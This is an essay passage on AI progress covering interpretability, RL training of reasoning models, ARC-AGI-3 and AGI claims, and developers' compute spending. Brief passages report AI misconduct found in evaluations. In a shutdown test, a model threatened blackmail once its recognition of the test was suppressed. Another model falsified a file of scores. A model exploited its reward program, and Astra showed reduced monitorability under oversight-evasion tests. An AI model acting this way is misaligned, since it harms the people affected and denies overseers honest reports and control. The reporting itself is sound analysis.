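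Park also points out that researchers could decode the adding network only because they recognised the mathematics in it. Later work on similar networks that learn to *multiply* on a clock face supports this. For some time, their method looked messy, with every frequency in use. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it looked that way because researchers were analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. With the right tool, they can see that the network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

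On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock. The mechanism turned out to be simple, so some of what looks hopelessly complicated in larger networks may be simple too. But someone has to think of the right way to look at it, and nobody knows how much of a language model has any short description.

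The people who build these systems say openly that they don't understand them. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2025). He calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise says that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

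The makers of trained neural networks can't say what most of the networks' parts do, and it is hard to think of another machine for which this is true. This lack of understanding is not entirely unprecedented, because surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full account of how they cause unconsciousness. But anaesthetics act on the brain, which people did not make.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe AI as "grown, not crafted" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean that engineers build the training process, which then forms the system's inner workings. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also calls AI systems "grown", according to a podcast summary of *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop, while Amodei, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*,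 set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

Comparing training a network to growing an organism is fair about where the network's mechanisms come from, but it makes them sound harder to study than they are. Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, replace some of them and rerun the same input, which biologists can't do with the cells of a whole animal. They can also edit the network's weights directly. They mainly lack a way to interpret what they record.

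### How much understanding is enough?

One could object that this sets the standard too high. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that understanding comes in degrees, and that an agent has some of it when it has an internal model that captures real patterns and makes reliable predictions. Freeborn is asking whether neural networks understand the world, but the definition can also be applied to the people who study them. By that standard, OpenAI understood something about GPT-4 when it forecast the model's loss from much smaller models. A tester who can predict which tasks a model will fail also understands something about it, even without examining its weights.

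The record supports this objection when the goal is to build more capable systems. The developers of GPT-4 and AlphaZero didn't need to know what mechanisms training would produce. The shortage of interpretability results is therefore little evidence that scaling will stop working, and little support for the theory-first claim.

Behavioural tests are often enough for deciding whether to use a system. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, a user can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000, however it works inside, as long as later cases resemble the tested ones. That estimate doesn't apply when an opponent searches for weaknesses. The Go program KataGo, for example, lost to a weak but specially trained player. The tests also don't cover traits nobody thought to test for, including some that one model can pass to another through seemingly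 unrelated data.

The guarantee also fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the Jacobian lens revealed patterns for "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing them puts the model in an artificial state, so this doesn't prove that it would blackmail anyone in real life. But it suggests that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test, which nobody could have known from its behaviour alone.

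Partly understood mechanisms are useful for raising suspicions that people can check by other means. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a program's performance but instead edited the file containing the scores. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers. Such a reading is a good reason for an auditor to look more closely, but its absence would not justify trusting the model, because the lens misses most of what goes on inside.

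To rule out a dangerous behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, people would need an explanation closer to the full one they have for the adding network. That network has only 12,769 possible inputs, though, so its developers could test them all. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and no one has fully explained one.

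## GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra: where more compute was not enough, and the claim of AGI

Until 2024, developers relied mainly on bigger pretraining runs, which then began to bring smaller gains than they had hoped. Reinforcement learning on long written reasoning restored fast progress. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said people might look back on one of the resulting models, GPT-6 Astra, as the first AGI.

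### Smaller gains from pretraining

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some of the company's researchers doubted it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters on the record that the gains from scaling pretraining had levelled off. A month later he explained that computers kept getting faster but developers were running out of new text, because there is only one internet.

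OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It didn't publish the training compute, but Andrej Karpathy, who had worked there, wrote that each half-step in a GPT version number stands for roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. OpenAI compared the model with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a far cheaper model that it had trained to reason at length:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
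|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, so more pretraining still helped. It also scored far higher than o3-mini on the test of factual knowledge, which makes sense because models learn facts mostly in pretraining. But it scored lower than o3-mini on the other three tests, even though o3-mini cost users about a seventieth as much per input token. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers within five months.

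Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the model had improved about as much as the company expected from the extra compute. If so, the scaling law held, and people were disappointed because a small drop in average error made so little difference, much as nostalgebraist had warned in 2021.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was much better at mathematics and programming, although Epoch AI estimated that its training had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Its explanation was that extra compute improved performance more when OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning, which was quicker to do with a smaller pretrained model. Epoch AI expected the next generation to be larger again. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in its largest run so far.

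### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but said little about how it was trained. The best public account of how to train such a model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 and later described the work in *Nature*.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to V3, a language model it had already pretrained. It gave the model problems and instructed it to write out its reasoning before a final answer. Simple programs compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek also checked the format of the response but did not otherwise score the reasoning.

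The model tried each problem 16 times, and the program scored every attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, but limits how far one update can go. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can get better at it.

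During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it more often rechecked a step or tried another approach, though DeepSeek had not programmed it to do either.

However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that V3 sometimes reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning, and that a flaw in DeepSeek's formula encouraged needlessly long wrong answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several models and found that, with a few hundred tries at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. An Nvidia team later reported that a model trained for much longer solved some problems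 the original never solved, so the limit may depend on the length of training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its scores. Rewarding right answers does nothing by itself to keep reasoning readable, and readable reasoning is one of the few ways to see what an opaque system is doing. Axios reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called the decline in monitorability serious, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

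DeepSeek found its method largely by trial and error. The decades-old mathematics of reinforcement learning explains how to raise an average reward, but nobody could have predicted from it that a language model would start to check its own work. DeepSeek also reported that two more elaborate methods had failed. The first was to score each step of the reasoning, but steps are hard to define, and the model learned to exploit the program that gave the scores. The second was a search like AlphaZero's, but a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model to evaluate unfinished arguments well enough.

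### Faster progress at a higher price

Reasoning models sped up measured progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and judged each curve mainly by how well it forecast the next six months of results. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

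The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning should help most because a program can check the answers. The fourth, built from unusual programming tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. At about the same time, developers also began letting models write much more before answering, and Epoch AI could not separate the effect of this from that of reinforcement learning.

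Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in two 2025 essays that this kind of progress takes a lot of computation. The limit Turing noticed on teaching by reward and punishment applies here too, because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning on long tasks yields between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

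*How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates the gains from longer reasoning and from more reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20 to about 80 percent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to about 66 percent, roughly half the gain. Each tenfold increase added a similar number of points, so matching the gain from longer reasoning would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning.

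Other research suggests that letting a model reason for 1,000 times as long improves its performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord concluded that getting the same gain from reinforcement learning alone would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, because it needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning does.

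Developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold the first few times because they started from so little. DeepSeek spent about 147,000 processor-hours turning V3 into R1, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million it spent on V3 itself. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total compute by less than half. A hundred times as much would have multiplied the total by about six, and a thousand times as much by about fifty. By July 2025, xAI was already presenting Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

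Ord's figures are rough, because the charts had no numbers on the compute axis and covered one model on one test. Newer methods may also get more out of the same compute. Progress since then hasn't obviously slowed, but that doesn't refute his argument, which was about how much compute progress takes. Most developers haven't said how much their recent reinforcement learning used.

### The critics and what they would build

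In March 2025, six months after o1 appeared, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey question was about reaching AGI by scaling "current approaches", but people sometimes quote this figure as a forecast that progress would stop. That forecast would have been wrong. Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the results described below go much further. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean pretraining could have answered "unlikely" and been right, since by then the leading developers were already adding something else. The survey also didn't establish what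 the doubters thought was missing, and the best-known critics disagree about that.

LeCun also objects that errors accumulate in a system that writes one token at a time. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 2,000 tokens stays on course only 14 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but R1's accuracy rose as its answers grew longer, partly because it had learned to notice mistakes and go back. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta tested his alternative by training V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts abstract features of video, on more than a million hours of footage. After another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up unfamiliar objects, which is impressive for robotics but still a long way from a general system. LeCun left Meta later that year to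 start a company based on this approach.

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argued in a 2025 interview that language models learn to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen in the world if they act. In his view, they have no goal against which their actions could be judged right or wrong. He wants instead an agent that learns from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs. Reasoning models partly answer his objection because they learn from the results of their attempts, but that learning stops when the developer releases the model.

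Sutskever says models generalise much worse than people. In November 2025 he compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a worse career than a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He expected 100 times more scale to make a difference, but not to transform what models can do, and said the field had returned to an age of research. He wants to build a system that learns as efficiently as a person, and guessed this would take five to twenty years. He hasn't said how he would do it, so outsiders can't judge the method.

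François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so already having many skills is poor evidence of it. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recounts Chollet's argument that language models are a dead end for AGI and that OpenAI set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas. Chollet prefers program synthesis, in which software, guided by a neural network, searches for a short program that turns a task's example inputs into its example outputs.

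This is now closer to what the large companies do. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main theme of that year's contest was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a program for a task, tests it and uses the feedback to improve it. Some entrants used networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining. The best entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, under tight limits on computation. Large reasoning models have since passed 90 percent with far more computation, and they also propose, check and revise, though in text.

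The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that neural networks need symbolic models of the world, with explicit objects and rules. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence rather than one missing ingredient, drawing on computing, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that nobody can reduce one level of description to another, so no single technical advance can satisfy all the constraints. That doesn't follow, because evolution is a single process and it produced creatures that satisfy the constraints at every level, even though economics may not reduce to biology. Bakshi does offer more than most critics by making five predictions and naming a type of test that could disprove each one.

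### Astra's results

ARC-AGI-3 is the best test of these criticisms so far because it measures how well a player learns new things. It consists of 135 small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every environment, and 458 people played them for ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Models scored almost nothing at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

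On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The weights were the same, but the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, was different. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations so they still fit.

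The fair comparison with earlier models uses the lower score, 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the Standard harness. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months is still enormous.

The higher score seems a more reasonable measure of what Astra can do, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But it measures a trained network together with a memory system that engineers designed. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to completing every level with an Nvidia harness.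 So part of what looked like a lack of intelligence in these models was a lack of usable memory, which people fixed without retraining them.

ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this extraordinarily vindicating. He has a point, since symbolic world models do seem to help. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no engineer built this one into Astra. A trained network wrote it, so the result is poor evidence that developers have to design such models themselves.

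OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, but Epoch AI withholds some, and a model with a score that high can have failed few of those. Astra also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers.

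Astra did less well on broader tests. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as the model it replaced. Astra did worse than that model on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, and it cost about 75 percent more per task. OpenAI's largest training run therefore did not improve this average score, although it produced very large gains on some tests.

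### Is it AGI?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*.

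ARC Prize replied that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world, and it had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus complained that Huang had given no definition. Marcus offered one with ten points, and Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that he thought Astra met one or two. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures would only matter if AGI has to match *every* human ability, which most definitions don't require.

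Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most work, with Astra's test scores. Astra scored 59.3 percent on realistic professional tasks and 41.4 percent on automating multi-step office work. The tests may be harder than an average day at work, and neither score directly compares Astra with people. Still, it is hard to describe a system as meeting that definition when it fails more than half of such office workflows.

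A more detailed definition shows which abilities are missing. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the ten-domain scores mentioned at the start, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
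| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Astra's results suggest that the gap in reasoning about new problems is now small. The score of zero for storing long-term memories is a bigger obstacle. Whatever a model learns after release has to fit in its notes or its conversation. The adapter that brought Astra to 99.9 percent keeps its reasoning for only one game, while an employee is still better at the job a year later because of what happened in the first week. Sutton wants to build this capacity for lasting learning first.

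Accurate retrieval has improved but is still poor. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining in 51 percent of cases, down from 92 percent for its predecessor.

AGI is usually defined as a system that can do most cognitive tasks. Astra comes close if those tasks are short and self-contained, but falls short if they include jobs that take months and depend on learning along the way. Brockman and his critics can therefore agree on nearly all the evidence and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

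### Results since October 2026

Other companies caught up on ARC-AGI-3 within weeks. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 percent in October, then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November. These scores probably come from adapters, since the list's figure for GPT-6 matches its adapter run and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either harness. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top of the scale. This happened to ARC-AGI-3 about six months after its release in March 2026.

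Other models in the same list show that a perfect score on one such test proves less than it seems to. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet designed the earlier versions to measure general learning ability too, yet a model can evidently do very well on them with little of the ability the next version measures. The same may turn out to be true of ARC-AGI-3.

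GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was a bigger improvement on broad tests than GPT-6 Astra was. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that it scored 62 on a revised Artificial Analysis index, about five points above GPT-6 Astra, and cost $4.00 per task instead of $6.24. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65.

Reliability is still a problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new Astra answered 62.5 percent of a set of analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could be as high as 92.5 percent, if it got each of the remaining questions right four times out of five. But someone who asked each question five times would get at least one wrong answer to more than a third of them, and would have to work out which answers were wrong.

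### Which claim this history supports

The 2020 version of the fixed-method claim now looks much weaker. GPT-4.5 doesn't rule out reaching AGI through pretraining alone with thousands of times more compute, but developers found and adopted a cheaper way to make progress. Today's version of the claim, which includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning, is still open. Ord's estimates suggest that this approach could become very expensive, and it isn't clear how more of the same training would give a model lasting memory.

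The trial-and-error claim fits this history best. Researchers found by experiment that a crude reward for right answers makes a language model reason, and engineers found that giving a model better external memory can help more than letting it think longer. Scale mattered throughout, because reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

There is little new support for the theory-first claim. Several critics were right that pretraining wouldn't be enough, but none of their alternatives has yet produced a more capable general system, and some of what they said was missing appeared in trained models without anyone designing it. This could still change if a system built from one of the critics' theories learns on the job where larger training runs and new tricks have failed.

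## Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's budget: what developers spend on

Budgets are also evidence of how developers expect to reach AGI, because computing time spent on a larger training run can't also be spent looking for a new method. Most AI companies keep their budgets private, but Anthropic had to publish part of its own on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus (an S-1) with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. A company is legally liable for false statements in an S-1, so its figures are more reliable than those in a blog post, though its statements about the future are still partly a sales pitch.

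### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's October filing left the total of its commitments blank. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the contracts described in the filing and got between $782 billion and $807 billion. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic reported a total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045.

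Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due.

Some of these contracts bind Anthropic much more tightly than others. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity. It may pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 it can leave the deal with 90 days' notice. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, said about 80 percent of the $518 billion Anthropic had disclosed by then was binding.

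Anthropic told investors in the draft that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute". It buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so it has to guess how much it will need before it knows what its next models will be like.

Anthropic's compute contracts are poor evidence that developers are committed to one fixed method. Reinforcement learning went from a minor part of training to a major one in about two years, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts for ten. The processors mainly multiply large grids of numbers, which almost every way of training a neural network requires. Anthropic is therefore betting that its future methods will need a lot of compute, whatever they turn out to be. It would lose that bet if somebody found a theory of intelligence that made AGI cheap to build, or if customers stopped paying.

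The contracts are only partly a bet on AGI, because the same processors can run existing models for customers. Anthropic estimates in the filing that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, and the hope of selling tools to those workers could justify buying a great many processors. The spending therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic is going all-in on superintelligence, though Cabot Wealth's investment newsletter *Anthropic’s S-1* argues that it makes this "abundantly clear". Anthropic does expect "Powerful AI", systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to the draft quoted in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

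OpenAI's plans are similar in size but less firmly documented. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A few months earlier, Sam Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that such announcements are provisional. Cabot Wealth says that nearly $450 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, so each company may end up spending more than $100 billion a year.

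Adding up the companies' announcements would overstate what the industry spends on AI infrastructure, because the same machines can be counted twice, once when Google builds a data centre and again when Anthropic signs a contract to rent it. Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, and they joined Nvidia and Broadcom in a $26 billion private share purchase alongside the public offering. These companies earn money from the compute that Anthropic buys, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in AGI than it looks.

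### Research takes more than customers do

How a developer divides its compute is more informative than how much it buys. Tom's Hardware worked out the following split from the S-1. The amounts are in billions of dollars, and the rows for free access and research are estimates:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
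| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Training, research and internal use rose from about half of the total to about two-thirds in a year when revenue grew fourteenfold. That revenue growth might have been expected to increase customers' share of the machines instead.

Anthropic also says it has operated in "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent serving customers. If it could have sold more, every processor it kept for research cost it revenue. Giving up those sales is better evidence that its managers believe in further research than any long-term contract, because they could have used the same machines profitably for customers.

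Part of the split has more ordinary explanations. Customers would leave if rivals had better models, so a company that only wanted to keep its present business would still have to do a lot of research. Customer demand also varies through the day, so some research may run on processors that would otherwise be idle. Anthropic treats compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it allocates it.

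Costs have risen quickly since. Observer reports compute spending of roughly $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies almost $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months. Compute spending fell from 251 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 percent.

The S-1 doesn't separate spending on a model's final training run from spending on the experiments before it. The best evidence on that split is about OpenAI. Epoch AI, working partly from press reports about the company's finances, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $2 billion going to serving users and about $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5, probably cost less than $1 billion in total. Most of the remaining $4 billion or more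 went to experiments, other research and models that OpenAI never released.

### Why spend so much on experiments?

A developer who was sure of the fixed-method claim would need some experiments, but not many. A thousand of the small models behind OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss would have used at most a tenth of the compute that GPT-4 did. The developer could fit its scaling law, choose the model's size and put about 90 percent of its research compute into the final run, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put in less than 20 percent.

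OpenAI's managers evidently didn't think the recipe was finished. They were paying to find out which changes to the data, the network or the training would help, as one would expect if the trial-and-error claim were true. They had good reason to in 2024, when experiments with reinforcement learning led to o1.

That year may have been unusual, though, and "everything except final runs" is a loose category. It can include the cost of generating training data with existing models, and it can include a very large run that failed or that OpenAI decided not to release, which is as much a bet on scale as a successful run. Experiments don't count directly against the theory-first claim either, because people can use them to test a theory, but there is no sign that the leading developers have a theory of intelligence they are testing.

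Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, described a similar division in December 2025, saying that about half of the company's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. He didn't say whether "effort" meant people, money or compute, so his figure isn't comparable with Epoch AI's. But he clearly stated the trial-and-error claim, and he controls one of the largest research budgets in the field.

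Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting much more heavily on a different method that would learn as efficiently as a person. It had raised about $3 billion by November 2025, when Sutskever explained how it could compete. He argued that large developers use much of their compute to serve customers and spread the rest over many products, so the gap in compute for research is smaller than it seems. He also pointed out that the researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 used no more than 64 processors for any one experiment.

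Anthropic's figures weaken the first of these arguments. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute, and $3 billion would cover only about three months of its spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Sutskever's point about the transformer is stronger, since it shows that a small group can find a very important method cheaply. Whether the group could also have shown how important the method was depends on how a method's advantage changes with scale.

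### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

AI systems improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better algorithms, meaning better ways to use it. Researchers usually separate the two by asking how much compute an older method would have needed to get the same result:

effective compute = actual compute × algorithmic efficiency

For example, if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms:

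share due to compute = log 5 ÷ (log 5 + log 3) = 59 percent

The other 41 percent would be due to algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this contribution in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year, so that a later model could reach the same loss with less compute. They found rapid algorithmic progress but concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more.

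This calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency is one number that applies to models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this assumption. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important improvements of that period from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Together these improvements accounted for a gain of less than 10 times. From published results, the team estimated that other improvements added less than another factor of 10. The combined gain was therefore less than 100 times, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

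Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing methods at several scales. Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Transformers had a better exponent in their scaling law, so their advantage over LSTMs kept growing with compute. When the team extrapolated this to large models, they could account for a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

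A small difference in exponents can have this effect. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to *C*^−0.05 for an old method and *C*^−0.06 for a new one, where *C* is training compute, and that the methods do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. (These numbers are invented.) To match the new method, the old one needs an amount of compute proportional to *C*^(0.06 ÷ 0.05), or *C*^1.2:

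| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method would need | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | none |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 times |

Suppose a developer goes from the old method at 10¹⁵ FLOP to the new method at 10²⁵. The result is as good as the old method would give at 10²⁷, so effective compute has grown by twelve factors of ten. If the developer adds the compute first, ten of those factors come from compute and two from the later change of method. If the developer changes the method first, the change has no effect, and the extra compute supplies all twelve. Both accounts are correct, because when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, there is no single way to divide the progress between the algorithm and compute.

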